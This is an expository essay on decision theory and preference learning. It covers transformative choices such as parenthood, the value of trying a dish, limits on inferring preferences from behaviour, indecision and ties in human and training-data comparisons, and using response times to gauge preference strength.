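The dispute also depends on what decision theory is for. Suppose someone takes an umbrella because she copies Mary Poppins's clothing choices, and taking it maximises her expected utility. Some theorists would call her choice rational, while others would require her to have reasoned her way to it from her beliefs and values. As Pettigrew points out, Paul's argument applies only to the second view, because only that view requires a person to have access to her own utilities. The argument also does not apply to economists who treat utilities as a summary of a person's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

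### Whether other people's testimony can supply the probabilities

Paul's main answer to Pettigrew is that a person who cannot imagine parenthood has to take the probabilities from other people, and that a choice made on that basis is not authentically her own. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes from the book, Paul warns of a future decided by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of personal deliberation.

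Some of the surveys Paul cites in her 2015 paper found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than people without children, though she calls the research mixed and controversial. In one of her examples, Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy. If Sally simply followed the survey averages, she would have to stay childless whatever she felt. If the averages favored parents instead, Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, would have to have a child. Paul finds both conclusions bizarre.

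Pettigrew responds that consulting other people is different from obeying them. He imagines a survey in which 70 percent of respondents from a population he belongs to value parenthood highly. With no other evidence, he would put his own chance of valuing it highly at 70 percent. If he then learned that the respondents' other values were all quite different from his, he would abandon that estimate. He uses the survey only as evidence about himself, much as people use medical statistics to decide whether to exercise.

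This seems right, and it suggests that Sally, who has long wanted a child, should learn from parents who had the same wish. Paul replies that research on such specific groups is in its infancy. She also suspects that more of it would be of limited help, because people would need experience to know which group they belong in. Her doubt is reasonable for parenthood, but it is a reason to treat the probabilities as rough, not to conclude that there are none.

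The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to relying on these probabilities for a different reason. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided whether to have an epidural does not know that her chance is one half. Moss holds that a probability can be a reason for acting only if it amounts to knowledge, and the statistic for everyone who gives birth does not give this woman knowledge of her chance.

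Pettigrew compares this with a doctor whose treatment cures 98 percent of trial patients and seriously harms 2 percent. Her patient may belong to a group with different odds, so she too would lack the knowledge that Moss requires. If that rules out relying on the trial, the problem applies to statistical evidence in general and is not specific to new experiences.

Pettigrew, Paul and Moss agree that people can rely on others' reactions when making small choices. According to Pettigrew, both Paul and Moss think this is quite acceptable when choosing between Vegemite and Marmite. Harriet can therefore use other people's reactions to estimate the probability that she will like green eggs and ham, and none of the three would consider this self-betrayal.

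### Learning one's utility from experience

Economists had a model of such a chooser nearly forty years before Paul's book. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot called it adaptive utility. In their model, a person does not know part of her own utility function, such as how much she enjoys a dish. She assigns probabilities to the possibilities, makes a choice, notices how much she enjoys the result, and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule before choosing again.

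If she will choose only once, her ignorance changes little, because she can treat the average of her possible utilities as her utility. But when she expects to choose again, today's dinner affects how well she can choose tomorrow's. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes early exploration as an investment in information. The more a person explores early on, the sooner she can determine her own utility function. Sequential choice remained the natural use for the idea, and it is the subject of Houlding's doctoral thesis, *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility* (2008).

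Harriet's dish shows how large the effect can be. Suppose now that the meal is worth +10 to her if she likes it and −6 if she does not, that refusing is worth 0, and that she puts her chance of liking it at 0.3. Eating it has an expected utility of

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2.

So if this is her only chance to eat the dish, she should refuse. More generally, if *p* is the probability that she likes it, she should eat it when 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above 0.375.

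Now suppose she will have one more chance to order the dish. She will order it again, and gain another 10, only if she likes it tonight. Eating it tonight is then worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 6 = 1.8, so she should eat it. Her taste and her probabilities are the same as before, and the answer has changed only because she can order the dish again.

### What a bite is worth

Harriet can do better than risk a whole plate. Suppose a bite gives her a tenth of what the meal would, so +1 if she likes it and −0.6 if she does not, and that she goes on to eat the meal only if she likes the bite. If she likes the dish she gets 1 + 10 = 11. If she does not, she loses 0.6 and stops. The plan is worth

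0.3 × 11 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 3.3 − 0.42 = 2.88.

Taking a bite is worthwhile when 11*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) is above zero, where *p* is the chance of enjoying the dish. This requires *p* to be above 0.6/11.6, or about 0.052. Someone who puts that chance at one in fifteen should refuse the meal but accept the bite.

| Harriet's chance of liking it | Eating the meal untried | Taking a bite first |
|---|---|---|
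| 0 | −6 | −0.6 |
| 0.05 | −5.2 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | −4.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.88 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.36 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from information. On its own, the bite has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12, so Harriet should expect it to be slightly worse than eating nothing. But suppose she could learn whether she would like the meal without tasting it. She would eat it if she would like it, which has a 30 percent chance, and refuse it otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Without the information, her best option is to refuse, for a utility of 0. The difference, 3, is the value of the information, and getting it by taking the bite lowers her expected utility by only 0.12.

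Information has value in this sense only because it might change what Harriet does. If she were leaving the country tonight and could have the bite but never the meal, the information would be worth nothing and she would be left with the −0.12. Paul's value of discovery does not depend on any later choice, so it would be unaffected, and a curious traveller might still take the bite.

The calculation uses the kind of numbers that Paul says Harriet cannot have, but they can be badly wrong without changing the advice. If the bite still counts for a tenth of the meal and her chance of liking it is still 0.3, she should take the bite unless disliking the meal would be worse than about −47, nearly eight times as bad as assumed. She should also take it if liking the meal is worth only 2. Paul's claim about parenthood is that the values cannot be known "with any degree of accuracy at all". That is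 hard to believe of a mouthful of egg, because Harriet has tasted unpleasant things before and can spit it out.

An imperfect trial can also be worthwhile. Some people dislike the first bite of a dish they would come to enjoy, and others like the first bite but tire of the dish halfway through. Suppose the bite pleases 80 percent of those who would like the meal and 10 percent of those who would not. If Harriet eats the meal only when the bite pleases her, the plan is still worth about 1.88.

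A bite will not tempt someone who is certain. If Harriet puts her chance of liking the dish at zero, even a taste has an expected utility of −0.6. (Robbie may hold a higher probability than she does, but he also has to count what his suggestions cost her.)

### Choices that allow no small trial

The bite is well worth trying because it risks little, she can stop afterwards, and it resembles the meal. Parenthood offers no comparable trial, because nobody can become a parent partially or temporarily and then decide. Looking after a niece also risks little and is easy to stop, but according to Paul it differs in kind from raising a child of one's own. It involves none of the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, and much of what parenthood is like comes from attachment to a particular child who does not exist yet.

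Paul may overstate the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Harman thinks caring for a much younger sibling provides at least some evidence about parenthood, and that Sharadin points to parts of it, such as lost sleep and lost money, that many people already know well. Evidence of this kind can shift a person's probabilities, but it is much weaker than the evidence someone gets about a food by tasting it. If people who would love parenthood and people who would regret it enjoy babysitting equally often, enjoying an afternoon of babysitting doesn't change the probabilities and so provides no useful information for the choice.

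In Pettigrew's invented example, parenthood has a utility of −12 for 30 percent of parents, 3 for 60 percent and 10 for 10 percent. Applying to adopt therefore has an expected utility of −0.8, and the prospective parent does better to stay childless, at 0. If she could find out beforehand which group she would join, she would apply only in the two favourable cases, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. A reliable preview would therefore be worth 2.8 to her, but none exists. She has to rely on the reports of people who are already parents, just as Harriet would have to rely on people who had eaten the dish if the only portion were a whole plate and she had to finish it. Becoming parents may also have changed those people, so that their reports reflect tastes she does not have now.

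Other large choices, such as Alice's between the library and the mine, fall between the two. A romance begins with coffee and then dinner, and either person can stop at any point, but they can't learn from those dates what decades together would be like. The closest thing to a trial of parenthood is having a first child, which can teach someone a lot about whether to have a second.

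## What refusals, pauses and undecided answers reveal

Robbie will rarely see Harriet taste the dish. Usually he offers green eggs and ham and she says no, which sounds the same whether she tried it last year and disliked it or has never tried it and wrongly thinks she dislikes it.

Finding out what it would take to change her mind does not settle the matter. In the first worked example, eating the dish had an expected utility of −1.2 for Harriet, who put her chance of liking it at only 20 percent. Imagine a squeamish Harriet who thinks her chances are even and still values a good meal at 10, but puts a bad one at −12.4 instead of −4. For her, eating the dish has an expected utility of

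0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12.4) = −1.2.

The pessimistic Harriet and the squeamish Harriet both refuse the dish, and both would accept it for any reward worth more than 1.2 to them. Robbie could find that threshold exactly and still not know which Harriet he was dealing with, yet they need different help. The pessimistic Harriet might change her mind if she heard that people with her tastes usually enjoy the dish. The squeamish Harriet already thinks she has a good chance of liking it, and would be more interested in a portion so small that disliking it would hardly matter.

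### Why watching her is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which includes her reasoning, biases and false beliefs, turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. An observer sees the policy and tries to infer the planner and reward function from it.

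An observer cannot infer Harriet's reward function from her policy alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simple, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. Harriet's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy.

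If Harriet always refuses the dish, the theorem leaves all of these explanations open:

- She dislikes it and avoids what she dislikes.
- She would love it but believes that it tastes foul.
- She would love it and always chooses whatever is worst for her.
- She wants nothing at all and refuses out of reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last two, silly as they are. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, and a program describing someone who wants nothing and acts by reflex needs little more than that. Describing someone who pursues the opposite of her wishes takes barely more code than describing someone who pursues them, since the program only has to reverse two signs. A realistic account of Harriet's tastes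 and mistakes would probably be longer than the reflex account, but they present this step as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the theorem.

The observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people tend to want or how well they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People rely on them whenever they judge that a friend wants something but is going about it badly. Such judgments often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions. Robbie can still try to infer preferences despite the theorem, but his conclusions will be only as good as his assumptions.

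Robbie can usefully assume that people who have eaten a dish know whether they like it, so "Have you ever had it?" is a very informative question. He can also ask Harriet how likely she thinks she is to enjoy the dish, which concerns her beliefs. To set those beliefs aside, he can ask whether she would want the dish if she knew she would enjoy the taste. If she keeps kosher, she will say no to this second question, but if she is put off by the colour, she may say yes. He can also tell her what is in the dish and see whether her answer changes.

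All of this requires Robbie to trust what Harriet says about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Even so, it is much safer to assume that Harriet remembers whether she has eaten something than to assume that all her refusals are informed.

### What one refusal is worth

Given that assumption, Robbie can calculate how much a refusal reveals about Harriet's taste. Suppose that 40 percent of all people would like green eggs and ham, and that Harriet has a 50 percent chance of having tried them, whether or not she would like them. People who have tried the dish refuse it if and only if they dislike it. Ninety percent of people who have not tried it refuse it, regardless of whether they would like it.

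Out of 1,000 people like Harriet, 500 have tried the dish. The 200 who like it accept, and the 300 who dislike it refuse. Of the 500 who have never tried it, 450 refuse, and 40 percent of these, or 180 people, would like it. That makes 750 refusals, 180 of them from people who would enjoy the dish:

180 ÷ 750 = 0.24.

Robbie's estimate should fall from 0.40 to 0.24. If he treated every refusal as informed, he would put it at 0 and never mention the dish again.

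Now suppose he also notices whether Harriet hesitates. Ten percent of informed refusals are hesitant, and so are 60 percent of uninformed ones.

| What Robbie observes | From people who have tried it | From people who have not | Would like it | Chance that Harriet would like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal | 300 | 450 | 180 | 0.24 |
| A hesitant refusal | 30 | 270 | 108 | 0.36 |
| A prompt refusal | 270 | 180 | 72 | 0.16 |

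Her pause is evidence about her taste only because it is evidence about whether she has tried the dish. After any refusal, the chance that she would like the dish is 0.4 times the chance that she has never tried it, which is 90 percent if she hesitates and 40 percent if she does not. The estimate cannot rise above 40 percent, however long she hesitates. If Robbie asked whether she had eaten the dish, the estimate would go straight to 40 percent if she had not and to 0 if she had.

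He would also be wrong to follow up only the hesitant refusals, because 72 of the 180 people who refuse a dish they would like do so promptly.

With the values from the earlier comparison of a bite and a whole meal, a bite is worth taking and the untried meal is not, whether the chance is 0.16, 0.24 or 0.36. So the pause matters only if suggesting a bite has a downside of its own.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. People tend to try what they expect to enjoy, so those who have never tried the dish may be less likely to enjoy it. If 80 percent of the people who would like it had tried it, and 30 percent of those who would not, half of all people would still have tried it, but a person who refused it would have about a 0.11 chance of liking it, rather than 0.24. Harriet may also have some idea of whether she would like it. If, among people new to the dish, everyone who would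 dislike it refused, along with 75 percent of those who would like it, nine in ten would still refuse, but the chance that a person who refused would like it would be 0.20 rather than 0.24.

The assumption about hesitation matters most, because changing it can reverse the conclusion. Perhaps people who know they dislike the dish pause to find a polite way of saying so, while people who have never tried it refuse without a thought. If we swap the two rates of hesitation, a hesitant refusal lowers the chance to 0.08 and a prompt one raises it to 0.31. Robbie therefore needs to know how Harriet behaves when she is sure before he reads anything into a pause. (Measured response times carry more information than the labels "hesitant" and "prompt", and psychologists interpret them with drift-diffusion models.)

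### Letting people say that they are undecided

Robbie could avoid some of this guesswork by letting Harriet say that she can't decide, but he would still have to interpret that answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what such answers mean by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Some had to pick a patient, and others could also answer "flip a coin".

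In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, and another 62 could flip the coin instead. For each case, the researchers noted which patient got more votes. Those who had to choose cast 751 votes for these majority patients and 149, or 16.6 percent, for the others. Those with the coin cast 581 votes for the majority patients and 74 for the others, and flipped the coin 275 times.

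Researchers often drop undecided answers or count each as half a vote for each side. McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods at the 1 percent significance level. When people had to choose, the less popular patients got 16.6 percent of the votes. When people could flip a coin instead, those patients got 11.3 percent if we drop the coin flips and 22.7 percent if we split them evenly. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 percent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose.

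That lean does not prove that people flip coins over unequal options. Someone who sees a slight advantage in one patient may flip the coin if she can and act on the advantage if she can't. The second study compared this explanation with others. It had 132 participants in each group after exclusions, and each of them judged 40 random pairs of patients. The researchers built five models of when people are undecided:

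- when the options are about equally good (Min-δ);
- when one option is far better than the other (Max-δ), which they included for completeness;
- when both options are poor (Min-U);
- when both options are good (Max-U);
- when neither option is better in every respect (Dom).

Each model gives a score to each of the three possible answers. The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the three scores. In Min-δ, the score for choosing a patient is that patient's utility minus the other's, and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the utilities differ by 0.5, the probability of flipping a coin is 55 percent, of choosing the patient with the higher utility 33 percent, and of choosing the other 12 percent. If the utilities differ by 2, the probability of flipping a coin falls to 27 percent.

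The researchers fitted the models to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 20. They left out 26 people who had the coin but never used it. For comparison, they added a standard logit model of choice, a model of random answering and a small neural network. In the table, the test score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the person's actual answer, so scores closer to zero are better. Pure guessing scores −1.10 with three possible answers and −0.69 with two.

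| Model | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Median test score | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) | Median test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal (Min-δ) | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Far apart (Max-δ) | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Both poor (Min-U) | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Both good (Max-U) | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Neither better in every respect (Dom) | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
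| Logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

No single explanation fits everyone. Near-equality between the options explains the answers well, and so does having two good options, at least when people can use the coin. The neural network is the best fit for the most people, but with the coin allowed its median score is worse than guessing, probably because it memorised the training answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether it ranked the models on training or test answers, so the medians are safer to rely on. The differences between them are small. A score of −0.83 means giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for the logit model's −0.90.

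Conflict between reasons may still contribute to indecision, even though Dom performed poorly. Dom scores each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst, so a model of milder conflict might fit better. Also, someone who thinks that two deserving patients should have equal chances may flip the coin without being undecided, and her answers would look like those of a person who cannot choose between good options. That reason for flipping a coin does not apply to breakfast, so the results may not carry over to Harriet.

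### What forced choices hide

If Harriet has to name one of two dishes and says "pancakes", she may want pancakes, not care, or have strong reasons for both dishes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) separates the last two cases by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag has little evidence for either, while someone choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers has a great deal for both. Standard choice models use only the difference between the totals, which is zero whether the totals are 0 and 0 or 9 and 9.

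Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues had conducted, each covering three choices. In 18 of them, they found at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, or saying that the choice was hard. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice would record only which patient this person picked.

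An undecided answer can also tell Robbie more than a firm one. Suppose pancakes beat porridge by 3 points on flavour and lose by 2 on health, and Robbie wants to know *w*, the weight Harriet gives to flavour, with 1 − *w* going to health. If she chooses pancakes, he learns that 3*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), so *w* is between 0.4 and 1. If she can't decide, *w* is probably close to 0.4. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a program needed considerably fewer questions to learn artificial people's priorities when they could report indecision. But the program mostly started with a correct model of how their indecision arose, and Robbie would not have one for Harriet.

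Some preferences do not show up in single comparisons, even when the person is sure of them. Suppose Harriet wants pancakes on slightly more than half of her mornings and porridge on the rest. If Robbie asks about each morning separately, she may choose pancakes every time, and he will then serve only pancakes. Flanigan and Si prove that a similar mistake can occur when a program learns how someone wants to divide resources between two recipients. The program learns to give one recipient everything, although the person wanted a nearly even split. An "undecided" button would not prevent this, because Harriet needs a way to express a preference about the whole week.

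An assistant built on a language model might also miss her indecision because the model itself tends not to express any. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney dilemmas to models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. In one set of 14 cases without that option, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time, and the models 0.2 to 6.2 percent. That comparison is a little unfair because it sets many people against one model answering repeatedly, and a single person might be just as consistent. The models' rare use of the coin is better evidence. After training on a small number of human decisions, the models expressed indecision more often but did not fully match the human pattern.

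### Ties in preference data

Developers train language models on large numbers of comparisons in which a person or a program picks the better of two answers. They usually interpret these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a positive strength. The probability that an answer wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The model does not allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers, and that the developers of Qwen2 kept only the best and worst of several answers.

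Chen and colleagues tried two older models that allow ties. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two answers is too small to notice. Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With the setting Chen and colleagues used for Davidson's model, two equally strong answers tie half the time. If one answer is four times as strong as the other, the stronger one wins 44 percent of the time, loses 11 percent and ties 44 percent.

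Researchers added tied pairs to the data for direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The language models then produced worse translations and summaries under the standard method, but not under either of two variants that model ties. These ties did not come from undecided people. For translation, the researchers took the two candidates with the closest automatic quality scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences, but its experiments also lacked ties labelled by people.

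Both tie models treat a tie as a sign that two answers are close in value. This is reasonable when a person is indifferent but may be wrong when she is conflicted. If Harriet can't choose between a blunt answer and a kind one, a program that treats them as nearly interchangeable will miss how much she values both honesty and kindness.

People often declare a draw on Chatbot Arena, a website where they compare answers from two unnamed language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three datasets from the site, with about 160,000 comparisons in all, of which 30 to 40 percent were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Leaving out those adjustments made the ratings 1 to 3 percent better, in relative terms, at predicting later results. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, draws were 37 percent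 more likely for the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a draw.

Tang and colleagues conclude that most draws do not show that two models are equally capable, though the answers themselves may have been equally good. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the user has no reason to prefer either answer, so many of these draws probably reflect indifference.

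Even when people state a preference, it may be too weak to last. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them, a small sample, repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". A yes-or-no format would have given those weak preferences the same weight as strong ones.

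### When hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

A decision can be hard because the facts are uncertain, even when the person knows what she wants. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that such decisions can reveal her values better than obvious ones.

The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having a heart attack incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so any pair can be scaled to sum to 1. Let *q* be the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having a heart attack. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*c*, and not treating has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *c*), so treating is better whenever *q* is greater than *c*.

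An observer can therefore find *c* from the probability at which she starts to treat. Suppose she sends home patients whose risk is 5, 12 or 18 percent and treats patients whose risk is 22 or 40 percent. Then *c* is between 0.18 and 0.22, so she considers a missed heart attack about four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if every test were perfect, *q* would always be 0 or 1. She would treat the sick and send everyone else home whether *c* was 0.01 or 0.99, and the observer would learn nothing about how she weighs the errors.

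Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions the observer needs to see. If 5 percent of patients have a risk within 0.05 above *c* and another 5 percent have a risk within 0.05 below it, 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If only 0.5 percent fall in each range, he needs 738. The observer can still recover *c* if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, provided he knows that she ignores everything else. If he doesn't know what she ignores, he needs more decisions and further assumptions.

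This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the right probability for each patient and that the doctor minimises expected cost. These assumptions fix her beliefs, so he can infer her values. If they are wrong, his inference is wrong too. Suppose she thinks every risk is twice as high as it is. She starts treating at a true risk of 10 percent because she thinks it is 20 percent. The observer then concludes that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad.

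The doctor is uncertain about her patient and Harriet about her own taste, but Harsanyi's trick gives both problems the same form by treating "Harriet would like this dish" as a fact about the dish. Harriet can then err by eating a dish she dislikes or by missing one she would have liked. By watching which unfamiliar dishes she accepts and refuses, Robbie could find her threshold, the minimum chance of liking a dish that she needs before she will eat it. He would then know how adventurous she is, but not whether she would like green eggs and ham.

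Robbie would also struggle to find the probabilities he needs. Hospitals can estimate a patient's risk from thousands of earlier patients, because later tests usually establish who was having a heart attack. But if Harriet turns a dish down, nobody finds out whether she would have liked it. Sometimes a person also doesn't know what trade-off they would make. If Alice has no idea how much safety she would give up for an interesting job, she may have no settled threshold for Robbie to find, and it may seem to move more as he observes more of her choices.

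## Inferring strength of preference from response times

So far Robbie has only sorted Harriet's refusals into prompt and hesitant ones, but he could also time them. If she turns down one dish in half a second and another in four seconds, he may be able to infer from the difference how strongly she feels about each. Psychologists have long found that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and they often explain this with the drift-diffusion model.

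### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose Harriet has eaten pancakes and porridge many times and is choosing one for breakfast. The model treats her decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards pancakes at an average rate *v*, which measures how much more she wants them. (If she prefers porridge, *v* is negative.) Noise also pushes the total up and down, because at one moment she thinks of syrup and at the next of how heavy she felt last time. She chooses pancakes if the total first reaches the upper barrier at +*a*, and porridge if it first reaches the lower barrier at −*a*. A high *a* means that she is cautious and needs a lot of evidence before she chooses.

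If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

probability of choosing pancakes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. When *v* is zero, the mean time is *a*². The first formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so the diffusion model extends a standard model of choice to include response times.

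If each choice of pancakes counts as +1 and each choice of porridge as −1, the mean choice is tanh(*av*). Every decision ends with the total at +*a* or −*a*, so the average final total is *a* times the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average final total is also *v* times the mean time. Robbie can therefore divide the mean choice by the mean time to estimate *v* ÷ *a*, the strength of Harriet's preference relative to her caution.

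With *a* = 1.5, the formulas give these values:

| Strength of preference (*v*) | Chooses the preferred option | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 0.37 | 2.67 |

When *v* doubles from 1 to 2, Harriet's choices change by less than five percentage points, but her mean time falls by almost half. When it doubles again, her choices hardly change and her mean time halves. Suppose Robbie watches her choose pancakes on 20 mornings out of 20. The probability of this is 38 percent if *v* is 1 and 95 percent if *v* is 2, so her choices alone don't rule out either value. Her average time over the 20 mornings would usually distinguish them, because it would be about 1.36 if *v* is 1 (with a standard error of about 0.2) and about 0.75 if *v* is 2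 (with a standard error of about 0.1).

A single response time is much less informative. Harriet takes longer than 3 units on about 23 percent of decisions when *v* is 0.2, and on about 7 percent when *v* is 1. One long pause therefore favours the weaker preference by a little over three to one, so Robbie should change his estimate only slightly.

### What times add to choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that asks customers whether to buy or skip each product. Most people skip most products, so their choices barely help the shop tell apart a product a customer mildly dislikes and one she cannot stand, but how fast she skips each one can help.

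Their formulas also show that response times add almost nothing to the information in Harriet's choices when she is nearly indifferent between two dishes, but a great deal when she is not. Suppose one observer sees only her choices and another also sees her times, and both know that *a* is 1.5. To estimate *v* equally well from many repeated decisions, the first observer needs about 6 percent more decisions than the second if *v* is 0.2, 3.3 times as many if *v* is 1, and about 34 times as many if *v* is 2.

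An observer who does not record response times could instead ask only about pairs of options the person values almost equally, where choices are most informative. But Li and colleagues point out that people take longer to answer such questions, and that the observer cannot tell which pairs are close without already knowing something about the person's preferences.

All of this relies on the diffusion model, in which the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, ask what response times reveal without that assumption. Suppose that on 60 percent of mornings Harriet slightly favours pancakes, by 1 point, and on the other 40 percent she strongly favours porridge, by 4 points. She picks pancakes more often, but porridge is better for her on average, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. If Robbie counts only her choices, he will get her preference backwards. He can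 detect the mistake from her response times, because she picks porridge quickly and pancakes slowly.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that Robbie can avoid this mistake by comparing Harriet's choices at every possible deadline. If by every deadline she has picked pancakes at least as often as porridge, then pancakes are at least as good for her on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The proof assumes only that she decides faster when the difference she feels at that moment is larger. In the example, pancakes fail the test because her fastest choices are all of porridge, and porridge fails because by the end she has picked pancakes more often. Robbie therefore can't conclude from the test which is better for her on average.

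### What people infer from each other's delays

People infer one another's preferences from response times. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) had participants watch other people decide how to split money with someone else. Depending on the condition, the observers saw the choices, the response times, both or neither. They could infer how generous a person was even from the times alone. They learned less from the times than from the choices, although in theory they could have learned about as much from either.

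Response times can reveal what someone wants if we compare several decisions, though a single fast answer might be a yes or a no. Suppose Harriet can have porridge now or wait for pancakes, and that *v* is 0.8 for a wait of 2 minutes and falls by 0.1 with every further minute. With *a* = 1.5, her mean time is longest for a 10-minute wait, at 2.25. It is 2.01 for waits of 6 or 14 minutes, and 1.56 for waits of 2 or 18 minutes. If Robbie already knows that she prefers short waits to long ones, he can work out from these times, without seeing her choices, that she is willing to wait for about 10 minutes.

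The observers in the experiment also had such background knowledge. They knew what the options were and that people differ in how much they care about others. Every decider knew exactly how much money each option would bring to each person, which makes their response times easier to interpret than Harriet's pause over a dish she has never eaten.

### Programs that learn from response times

Li and colleagues used the ratio of mean choice to mean time in a program that has limited time to find the item a person likes best. The program describes each item by a set of features and models the person's utility as a weighted sum of them. It shows the person pairs of items to choose between, calculates the ratio for each pair and fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. The usual program for this task fits the weights to the choices alone, by logistic regression.

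In a first simulation, each program learned from 50 answers. The choice-only program improved as preferences became stronger but then got worse, because the simulated person always chose the same way and her answers stopped providing information. The program that also used response times did better, especially when preferences were strong.

Li and colleagues then used three datasets on food. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that gave an even chance of either of two foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack. In the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to each person and used it to run 300 simulations of each program. On all three datasets, the program that used response times picked the wrong item less often than the programs that used only choices. It did about as well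 when it could not separate the time spent deciding from the time spent taking in the options.

The choices and response times in this test came from fitted diffusion models, and the program assumes that people follow such a model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model describes, but not whether they do. Clithero (2018), who supplied the dataset of 31 people, provides more direct evidence. He fitted a diffusion model to their answers about the reference snack and tested it on their later choices between pairs of snacks. Using their real response times improved the predictions.

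Li and colleagues' program chooses its own questions and assumes a simple utility function, whereas developers of language and image models usually train a neural network on a fixed collection of comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the method to that situation. In such a collection, each pair of options may appear only once, so a program has to estimate the mean response time for a pair from other pairs, and errors in that estimate distort the estimated strength of preference.

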